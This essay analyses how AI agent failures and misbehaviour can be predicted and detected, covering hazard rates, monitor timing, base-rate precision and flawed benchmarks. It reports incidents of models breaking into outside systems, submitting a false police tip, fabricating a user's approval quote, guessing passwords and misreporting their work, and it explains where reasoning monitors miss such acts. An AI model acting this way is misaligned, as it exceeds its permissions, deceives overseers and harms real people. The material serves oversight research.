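Even without a visible sign, an operator may still be able to predict failure from how long a run has lasted, depending on how the hazard rate changes over time. The hazard rate is the chance that a run that has not failed yet will fail in the next moment. It rises for a part that wears out but is constant for radioactive atoms, which is why they have a half-life.

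The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a half-life too. He used data from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the evaluation organisation METR. They timed software tasks by how long people need for them, and estimated the length at which each agent succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon. If a task is a long series of steps and the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each, then the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length t:

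S(t) = e^(−λt), with a half-life of (ln 2)/λ

Here λ is the hazard rate. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, measured in human working time.

If the hazard were constant, a run's age would not help predict its remaining life. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at every step. Half of all long runs would fail by about step 34, but a run that had already survived 100 steps would still have an even chance of lasting another 34. As Ord points out, the half-life is the median remaining life from any moment. The best prediction is therefore the same number at every step. With α at 20%, even the best number would pass the alpha-lambda test only about 15% of the time.

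The data never fitted a constant hazard perfectly. It implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model in reliability engineering that allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The constant s sets the timescale. The hazard rises if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1 and is constant if k equals 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If the hazard does fall, a run that has lasted a long time is less likely to fail in the next moment than a new one. Wear has the opposite effect, making a machine more likely to fail as it ages.

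Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of this kind can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 20% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry 1%, the average risk at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining runs is only 3%. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

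Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs should do better. In Zhao's model, where P₁ is the chance that one run succeeds and P₂ the chance that two both do, the relationship is

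P₂(t) = P₁(2^(1/k) t)

Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. Results from the newer release were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because the data never include the same task at two lengths. Errors might build up within a task, or tasks that take people longer might be disproportionately hard for agents. For now, an operator has little basis for predicting failure from the number of steps an agent has taken. That does not settle whether the agent's condition gives any warning, just as it did not for Nowlan and Heap's aircraft parts.

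### How late the usual signals come

An obvious measure of an agent's condition is its confidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence predicts failure before a run ends. They ran five models with downloadable weights, the largest with a trillion parameters, on three sets of hard research questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Li and colleagues also calculated four measures from the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of its least likely token.

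Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The average AUROC for stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the final step. Combining the signals didn't help.

At the halfway point, raising an alarm whenever confidence was below 80 caught 62% of the failures, and 68% of the alarms were right. Raising an alarm on every run would have been right almost as often, because 62% of all runs failed. At the final step, the same rule caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of its alarms were right.

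Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent may rightly have low confidence in one line of search, abandon it, and find the answer by another. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change of direction, but the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. In a further test with one model, confidence became more predictive after the last change on easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

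One weakness of the main experiment is that Li and colleagues asked agents how likely the current step was to yield useful information, rather than how likely the run was to succeed. But they also tested one of the models with two prompts that asked about eventual success, and the signal was again weak until near the end.

If changes of direction are the cause, stated confidence should be more useful on tasks where starting again is harder. The results for coding fit this prediction. An agent that edits files has to continue from the changed files, and on a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents changed approach about a quarter as often as on BrowseComp. Halfway through the command-line runs, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

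A second language model that looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches also did better than the agent's own confidence early on. It had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through one model's BrowseComp runs, compared with 0.56 for confidence. Agents may therefore show signs of trouble that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Giving a warning's timing as a percentage of the run can make the warning sound more useful than it is, because an operator can't tell when a live run has reached its halfway point. For the outside benchmark AFTraj-2K, Dubey reports the timing in steps instead. Of the 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault's onset, and only 6.9% (53 runs) continued for nine steps or more. Dubey's main monitor caught 37 failures in total. It caught about half of the 53 longest, or roughly 27, and none of those that ended within three steps.

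The same monitor can catch a smaller share of one agent's failures than another's simply because that agent fails faster. Dubey gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model the same research task with the same planted faults. Gemini's faulty runs continued for a median of four steps after onset, and Qwen's for eight. The monitor caught 38% of Gemini's failures and 57% of Qwen's, but the difference almost disappeared when Dubey compared only failures with similar numbers of steps left.

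The experiment closest to predicting remaining useful life asks agents to predict how much of their budget they still need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, web research, software repair and warehouse management. They then replayed the beginning of each run to the same model and asked it to either estimate a range for the tokens, money or other resources it would need to finish or declare the task impossible.

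All five models were too optimistic. In runs that failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth. In software repair, the predicted range contained the true figure between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Training a small model specifically to make these predictions raised its rate to only 47%, which would still be too unreliable for a plant to schedule bearing repairs by.

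### Earlier signs

A model's activations can give earlier warning than simple measures of its behaviour. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations after each round whether a run would fail. They tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated online shop. For one model in the crafting game, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. For another model in the shop, it was only 0.59 after the first round but 0.90 by the third. A detector using only simple measures of behaviour was barely better than guessing in the first round and became useful around the third or fourth, by which time more than a third of the runs had ended.

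Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs at any of the first six rounds. The main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded, and this risk grows with each check. If two checks each wrongly stop a different 2% of the good runs, 4% are lost. The researchers therefore chose the thresholds together, so that a set share of good runs would survive all six checks. With a target of 90%, this reduced the number of tokens the agents generated by between 25% and 60%.

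To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly stops at most 1% of good runs, an operator needs to test it on at least 299 successful runs and find that it stops none of them. The probes were also tested on the same kinds of task they were trained on, and their early warnings may partly reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a fault in the run.

Most of this work concerns ordinary task failure, but Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, looked for signs of an unsafe answer. They gave harmful requests to small models that write out their reasoning before answering, and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer would comply or refuse. The probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, whereas guessing scored 27 on a similar test. Chan and colleagues judged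 that the probe needed about half the reasoning to make a reliable prediction.

This warning comes before the model answers, so in principle a monitor could prevent the harm. The written reasoning was a less reliable warning, because models sometimes wrote that a request was illegal and then complied anyway. However, these models answered a single question and did not try to hide anything. An agent that misbehaves deliberately over many steps might produce a different signal or none.

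Most companies that run agents don't have access to activations, so other groups have tried to get earlier warning from the log. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, studied 2,183 runs in which agents used websites. They counted repeated actions, loops and errors. They also asked the agent for its next action several times and measured how much the answers varied. A monitor using both sets of measurements had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.85 on unfinished runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents' stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.69.

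These figures measure something different from Li and colleagues' results. Pan and colleagues used a language model to find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and counted a run as faulty only from that step on. The monitor had to notice that the error had already happened, rather than predict whether the run would eventually fail. This is closer to detecting a pit than to predicting one, so the figures are little help in estimating how much time remains.

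How early to raise the alarm is partly a choice. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to rate how strongly each turn in failed customer-service chats, other dialogues and agent runs pointed to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns received a high rating. On average, the first such turn came between 59% and 84% of the way through, depending on the type of task. The models had access to the outcome, which probably made the signs look clearer than they would have been at the time.

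Because the evidence comes late, a monitor that alarms early has to guess more. Baidya and colleagues train a monitor to maximise

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay

This α differs from the α in the alpha-lambda test. It sets how much the operator values a correct alarm over an early one. An operator can change it at any time without retraining the monitor, choosing a low value if a late alarm would be dangerous and a high one if false alarms would overwhelm the staff. This approach scored 3% to 42% better than earlier methods on a measure that combines accuracy and earliness. But no setting can provide evidence that isn't there yet. Even with unlimited delay, a simple threshold on the failure predictor was right about 95% of the time for simulated household tasks but only 68% of the time for conversations about donating to charity.

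### How much time a response needs

Three steps of warning may be enough for software but too little for a person. If each step takes ten seconds, the warning lasts half a minute. Software can pause the agent within a second, but a reviewer who needs five minutes to read the log would finish four and a half minutes after the failure. A person can therefore use such a warning only if software pauses the agent first.

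Even an automated monitor may have no time to act if a single step causes the harm. An agent can cancel the wrong passenger's ticket with one tool call, and the earlier steps may all look normal. The P-F interval then runs from when the model starts to generate the call to when the harness executes it. An operator can lengthen this interval by making the harness hold risky calls until a monitor has checked them.

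An operator can also get weeks of a different kind of warning, because an agent's failure rate may rise gradually after a change to a tool, a prompt or the model, much as a pump's vibration does. Suppose an agent handles 200 runs a day and its failure rate rises from 5% to 7%. That shift is about 1.3 standard deviations of the daily rate, so a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would detect it in about six days on average. By then the agent would have failed about 24 more customers than usual. The alarm comes too late to help them, but the operator can then fix the problem for later customers.

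Following trends works for ordinary failures because they are common enough to have a rate. A rare and serious act has no trend to follow, and the operator may learn of it only afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes cases where Claude models acted on real websites without anyone intending it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage.

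In this case, Anthropic found the tip about two months after the failure, so the lead time was negative. A test that scores only warnings before a failure would count this as a miss, just as it would if Anthropic had found the tip an hour after the failure. The difference is large for the people affected, because detectives could have spent those two months following the tip if they had believed it.

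A long delay also gives the same fault time to recur. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs a day and a similar fault occurs once in 10,000 runs. If nobody noticed for 60 days, it would occur about six times. An operator who reviewed each day's runs and recognised the first case would probably prevent the second.

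## How many alarms would be right?

A timely alarm is useful only if staff can trust it, and that depends heavily on how common the fault is. The same detector could be correct in about 99% of its alarms for ordinary agent failures but less than 1% of its alarms for serious misbehaviour. Published scores often don't show this difference, because faults are far more common in most test sets than in deployment.

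### The same detector on three problems

Three numbers determine a detector's precision: the base rate p (the share of all cases in which the fault is present), the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Of all cases, a share pd are faulty and set off the alarm, while a share (1 − p)f are healthy and set it off anyway. The precision is therefore

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy cases. An operator could use it to look for pumps that are about to fail, agent runs that fail at their task, or agent runs that contain serious misbehaviour:

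| | Failing pumps | Failed runs | Serious misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases monitored | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Base rate | 2% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Faulty cases | 20 | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 18 | 450 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 10 | 5 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 65% | 99% | 0.9% |

The detector is equally accurate in every column. But the million runs include almost 10,000 healthy runs for each bad one, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 111 false alarms for every correct one.

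Such an alarm is still informative because it multiplies the odds of a fault by d/f, which here is 90. Before the alarm, the odds that a run contained serious misbehaviour were 1 to 9,999. Afterwards they are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The operator has good reason to check that run before others, but not to assume that the agent misbehaved.

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of the flagged records would come from intruders. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would. The detection rate matters much less, since a detector that caught 70% of the intruders'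 records instead of all of them would only lower the share from two-thirds to 58% in the first case.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the fault is. Axelsson expected that a security officer whose alarms kept turning out to be false would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate.

The false-alarm rate and the base rate also have to use the same unit. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy steps, rather than 1% of healthy runs, and each run has 20 steps. If the detector's errors at different steps are independent, it will flag 18% of healthy runs, and only about one misbehaviour alarm in 2,000 will be right. Dubey's monitor avoids this problem because its threshold limits the share of healthy runs it flags.

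### Getting more of the alarms right

For half of the misbehaviour alarms to be right, false alarms must be as common as correct ones, so (1 − p)f must equal pd. If the detector still catches 90% of the bad runs, f must be 0.009%, which means a false alarm on about one healthy run in 11,000.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but makes the detector miss more faults. If the scores of healthy and faulty runs follow two bell curves of the same width, a detector with the rates above has an AUROC of about 0.995. Raising its threshold until half of its alarms were right would cut the number of bad runs it catches from 90 to about 36 out of 100.

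Adding a second check works better, at least in theory. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, examines only the runs the first one flagged, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Because it examines only 10,089 runs instead of a million, it can be much slower and more expensive per run than the first.

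The calculation depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and they often don't. An authorised security test looks like an attack, so it might fool both of them. If ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, the second check will confirm this share of the first one's:

f + ρ(1 − f)

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit:

| Correlation ρ | False alarms that remain | Alarms that are right |
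|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 595 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2,080 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 5,049 | 2% |

The table assumes that the second check still confirms 90% of the correct alarms. Two detectors that read the same data could easily be this similar. Scores from two of Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97.

A check can also share a mistake with the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

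Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records of these incidents. One type, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might not have helped. A record of which outside computers the model contacted would have been more independent evidence, much as an oil sample is a useful check on a pump's vibration readings.

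Anthropic ran a two-stage search for similar incidents. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from evaluations and training, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 770,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents (seven runs in total) and no others as serious.

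The two stages used different evidence, which is an advantage, but a second stage can't recover what the first one misses. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access that included one of the four incidents.

### How common machine faults are

Failures are common among some machines, but the share that fail depends on the period an alarm covers. Eduardo Pinheiro, Wolf-Dietrich Weber and Luiz André Barroso of Google studied more than 100,000 disk drives in *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (2007). About 1.7% of drives failed in their first year, and the annual failure rate for three-year-old drives was over 8%. The storage company Backblaze reported an annual failure rate of 1.57% across its roughly 300,000 drives in 2024.

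Suppose the detector that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy cases gives each of Backblaze's drives one verdict a year. About 59% of its alarms would be right. If it instead predicted every month whether each drive would fail in the next month, the base rate would be about 0.13%, and only 11% of its alarms would be right. If it predicted every day whether each drive would fail the next day, 0.4% of its alarms would be right, a lower share than for the agent misbehaviour.

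Drive makers dealt with this by raising few alarms. *Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Failures in Hard Drives* (Joseph Murray, Gordon Hughes and Kenneth Kreutz-Delgado, 2005) cites manufacturers' estimates that the drives' built-in warnings caught only 3% to 10% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If those rates apply to a year of use and drives fail at Backblaze's rate, between a third and three-fifths of the alarms would be right. Owners can tolerate the missed failures because they keep copies of their data. An operator whose agent can do irreversible damage has less reason to accept such a low detection rate.

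Better software could not have caught every failure from the same readings. In Google's study, 56% of the drives that failed showed none of the four strongest warning signs, such as errors when the drive scanned its own surface. A detector that used only those signs could therefore have caught at most 44% of failures, whatever its threshold.

### How common agent failures are

Ordinary task failures are so common on benchmarks that false alarms hardly matter. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed three main collections of runs, in which agents failed 52%, 58% and 83% of the time. It also cites earlier work that found failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent systems.

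Newer agents fail less often on the same tasks, but benchmark designers keep making harder tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 55.8% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult engineering and scientific tasks, and scored 73.4% on CursorBench, which uses coding tasks typical of the Cursor tool's users.

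An agent that does routine work probably fails less often than one on a benchmark. But even if only 5% of its runs failed, 83% of the detector's alarms would be right. The operator would still have to decide whether acting on them was worthwhile.

Some bad behaviour is uncommon but not extremely rare. Anthropic screened training runs for cases in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. It found them in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's runs on one set of training tasks. The screening tool was designed to flag only clear cases, so the true rate may be higher. At 0.18%, about 14% of the detector's alarms would be right. That might be acceptable if a quick look at the log could settle each case.

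### How common serious misbehaviour is

Published rates of more serious behaviour vary enormously, largely because they count different things:

| Behaviour | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 works around a restriction | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions inside Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 tries to launch other agents with permission checks turned off | Under 0.001% | The same |
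| Claude models break into outside systems | 6 in about 141,000 | Security-test transcripts with suspected internet access |
| The same behaviour in the wider search | 7 in about 481 million | Transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions that affect real people | 9 in 43 | Runs of one security test |

The break-in rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. It is about one in 23,500 in the narrower search and one in 69 million in the wider one, although six of the seven runs are the same. The wider search included many transcripts in which the model had no way to reach an outside system.

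The last row comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The 21% rate is therefore a poor guide to customers' everyday use, but it shows how common an otherwise rare behaviour can become when the setting changes. In a more extreme case, Anthropic gave Claude models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password, and every model tried to guess the password in every run.

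The rates from Anthropic's internal traffic are closer to normal use, though that traffic also includes evaluations. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic gave the same upper limit of 0.01% for similar behaviour by Claude Opus 5.

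These limits apply to completions. A completion is usually a single model response, and an agent run can contain dozens. If each run had 50 completions and the behaviour were spread evenly among runs, behaviour found in 0.01% of completions would affect about 0.5% of runs. The rates also cover only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring caught.

An operator can't estimate the base rate by counting alarms. The detector from the worked cases flags 1.009% of all runs if one run in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and 1% if none does. That difference is too small to notice when the false-alarm rate is uncertain, so someone has to investigate the alarms to find out how many are real.

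### What an absence of cases proves

Many operators will have found no serious misbehaviour at all, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the data:

p ≈ 3/n

An operator who has checked 1,000 runs and found nothing can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million runs would include about 3,000 cases. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the operator would need to check about 30,000 runs and find nothing. If the check catches only half of the real cases, the operator would need about 60,000.

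The same calculation gives the 2.4% upper limit on the false-alarm rate of Dubey's explicit checks. At that limit, a million runs would produce 24,000 false alarms. An operator would need about 33,000 healthy runs without a false alarm to show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one healthy run in 11,000.

Detection rates are even harder to establish, because the operator needs real cases. Anthropic found that the cyberattack detectors it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. But a detector that caught only 37% of such incidents would have about a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the same outside company had built all the tests.

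The formula also assumes that the checked runs resemble future ones. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. More runs of the existing tests would have lowered 3/n without showing how models behaved in that situation. Anthropic writes in its system card that behavioural tests are inherently limited because no feasible number of them could characterise the rarest behaviour well.

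The system card also reports that monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. This is reassuring about behaviour the monitoring can recognise, but less so about deception that leaves a normal-looking record. A monitor that misses nearly all such deception would find almost no cases however common it was.

### Test sets with too many faults

Researchers need plenty of faults to measure a detection rate, so they often make a test set about half faulty. In TrajAD's test data, for example, each faulty run is paired with the healthy run it came from (Liu et al.). This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it inflates any score that includes precision.

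F1 is one such score. The detector in the worked cases has an F1 of 0.94 when half the runs are faulty and 0.02 when one in 10,000 is. If TrajAD's F1 of 0.82 came from 82% precision and an 82% detection rate, it must have wrongly flagged 18% of healthy runs. At those rates, if an operator's agent failed in 5% of runs, only about 19% of TrajAD's alarms would be right.

OpenAI has used language models to look for bad behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break its rules for them in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in other conversations. This signal is weak compared with an alarm that multiplies the odds by 90, but it can help decide which conversations to examine first.

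Sheahan then compared several models as judges on a test set that deliberately contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does. GPT-5 had a higher F1 than the older models o3 and o1. The ranking is useful, but an operator can't tell from the F1 scores how many alarms would be right in deployment.

AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of faulty cases. But it can be high for a detector that uses no information about the run it is scoring.

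### Hard tasks and failing runs

Because some tasks are much harder than others, a detector that identifies hard tasks can rank most failed runs above most successful ones without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the two abilities separately, using collections in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores every run by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without using any information from the run itself. Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs from the same task. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is 0.90. Within each task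 the AUROC is 0.50, because every attempt gets the same score.

Researchers usually pool the runs from all tasks. The pooled AUROC is then a weighted average:

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(across)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task. It is 18% in the example but was at most about 0.07% in the real collections, because they contained hundreds or thousands of tasks. A pooled AUROC therefore contains almost no information about whether a detector can tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

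One collection contained 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on software tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on the early turns of these runs, using measurements such as message lengths, errors and repetition. They compared it with a predictor that knew only how often the same model had failed at the same task:

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
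|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Task difficulty only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Many published failure predictors have a pooled AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. The predictor that used no data from the current run matched or beat them all, although an operator could not have used it to decide which attempt to stop. It also needed a record of earlier attempts, which an operator won't have for a new task. But on a collection with ten types of task, a predictor that used only the benchmark's difficulty ratings and task types still had a pooled AUROC of 0.83.

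Other researchers' monitors did no better within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one called Automata and reproduced its published pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but after one turn its AUROC within a task was 0.507. Another monitor, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.72 before the agent had done anything, which was possible only by recognising the task. Its AUROC within a task was between 0.49 and 0.52 after the first step. Overall, the early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks.

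They also tested Dubey's one-class monitor on 67,074 runs by a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Even its pooled AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.55 during the first thirty steps. Later in the runs, its within-task AUROC reached 0.55 to 0.57. These failures occurred naturally in software work, so the result agrees with the monitor's poor performance on other unplanted failures.

Reading the model's activations didn't help either. Probes on two models had an average AUROC of about 0.51 within a task during the first ten turns. The test on one model was large enough that it would probably have detected an AUROC of 0.554 or more, so a strong early signal is unlikely, though a weak one is possible. Ruan and colleagues' probes, which seemed to predict failure after a single round, may therefore have been detecting task difficulty, though they monitored different models on different kinds of work.

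Some evidence about the run itself appears later, especially for weak agents. Among 17 models on one benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds for newer agents, their failures will be harder to predict than those in most published tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warn that the models differed in more than ability, so the cause is uncertain.

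### How accurate a monitor must be to save money

A monitor with a low AUROC might still be worth using if stopping bad runs freed enough computing power for better ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many tasks the agent solved.

Choosing the right tasks made a large difference. With two million tokens, an agent that worked through 500 tasks in order solved 53. When a program chose tasks by their expected chance of success per token, using another model's results as a starting point, the agent solved 162. With the best possible choice of tasks, made with full knowledge of the success rates, it solved about 173.

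Stopping runs early helped much less. In a test on 250 tasks, a policy that stopped runs when Automata predicted failure solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the policy that chose tasks well. Combining the two lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which was within the margin of error. The test favoured early stopping, because it counted only the tokens the agent had used before the monitor stopped it.

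Simulations tested how accurate a monitor would have to be if it decided at the fifth turn whether to stop a run. With a budget of ten million tokens, stopping runs early helped only if the monitor's AUROC within a task was at least about 0.84. With five million, it had to be about 0.93. If the monitor's mistakes were concentrated on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On another collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

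These thresholds come from replayed software tasks, and an operator who values an avoided error more than a solved task would have a different threshold. Monitors that wait longer may do better. A system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which raised no alarms during the first 20 steps, reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% while wrongly stopping 5% of good runs. Its designers trained it on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task.

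A detector of serious misbehaviour could have a similar flaw. Suppose researchers mixed AISI's 43 test runs with a million ordinary runs without misbehaviour. A detector that flagged every security test with internet access would catch all nine bad runs and wrongly flag only 34 others. Its pooled AUROC would be above 0.9999, but it would detect only the dangerous setting and couldn't distinguish the nine bad runs from the other 34 in that setting.

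### Similar flaws in machine benchmarks

Maintenance researchers have struggled with misleading tests for years. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2021), Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised the most popular collections of sensor and server data. Many of the anomalies were so obvious that one line of code could find them, including about 86% of the problems in a widely used Yahoo collection. Some labels were wrong. In a few of NASA's data sets, one continuous anomaly took up more than half the test data.

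Wu and Keogh also found that faults often came near the end of a recording, because the machine stopped soon afterwards. A detector could therefore do well just by giving later readings higher anomaly scores. Agent tests leak similar information when researchers check a predictor after a fixed percentage of each run, because that point depends on the run's final length. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested Automata 25% of the way through each run, its AUROC was 0.63, but it fell to 0.57 when they used a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run. Final length alone, which no live monitor could know, had an AUROC of 0.61.

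Point adjustment, a common scoring rule for sensor data, can also make a poor detector look good. A fault usually lasts for many readings, and a detector that flags any one of them gets credit for all of them. Siwon Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that random anomaly scores could match or beat the best published methods under this rule.

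Suppose a pump produces 1,000 readings, including a fault that lasts for 100, and a detector flags 5% of all readings at random. On average, it flags 5 faulty readings and 45 healthy ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.07. But it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one faulty reading. Point adjustment then counts all 100 as detected, which raises the F1 to about 0.8. The same would happen in a test on agents if it scored individual steps and gave full credit for flagging any step after a fault began.

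A better maintenance score has to reward early alarms without rewarding constant ones. Christian Gück, Cyriana Roelofs and Stefan Faulstich designed one for wind turbines in *CARE to Compare* (2024). CARE stands for coverage, accuracy, reliability and earliness. Coverage measures how well the detector flags readings in the period before a fault, and it penalises false alarms more than missed readings. Accuracy is the share of readings in healthy periods that the detector does not flag. Reliability treats each period as a single case and counts a fault as detected only after repeated alarms. Earliness gives more credit for alarms nearer the start of the period before a fault.

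A detector that flagged everything would score well on earliness but fail on accuracy, and one that raised an alarm only at the last moment would score lower on earliness. A similar score for agents would need to measure earliness in steps or seconds, not as a share of the run.

CARE still doesn't solve the base-rate problem. Its data contain 44 periods that end in a fault and 51 healthy ones, a far higher share of faults than is normal for a wind farm. An operator can partly correct for this by using Bayes' rule to combine the detection and false-alarm rates from a test with the real base rate. The result will be reliable only if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same in deployment.

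## What counts as normal when the agent and its tasks keep changing?

A detector keeps its false-alarm rate only while new healthy runs resemble its baseline. A new model, tool or group of customers can suddenly make an agent's runs stop resembling it. Operators can refit a monitor after changes they know about, and some newer statistical tests need fewer assumptions than a control chart. But these tests only detect change, so someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

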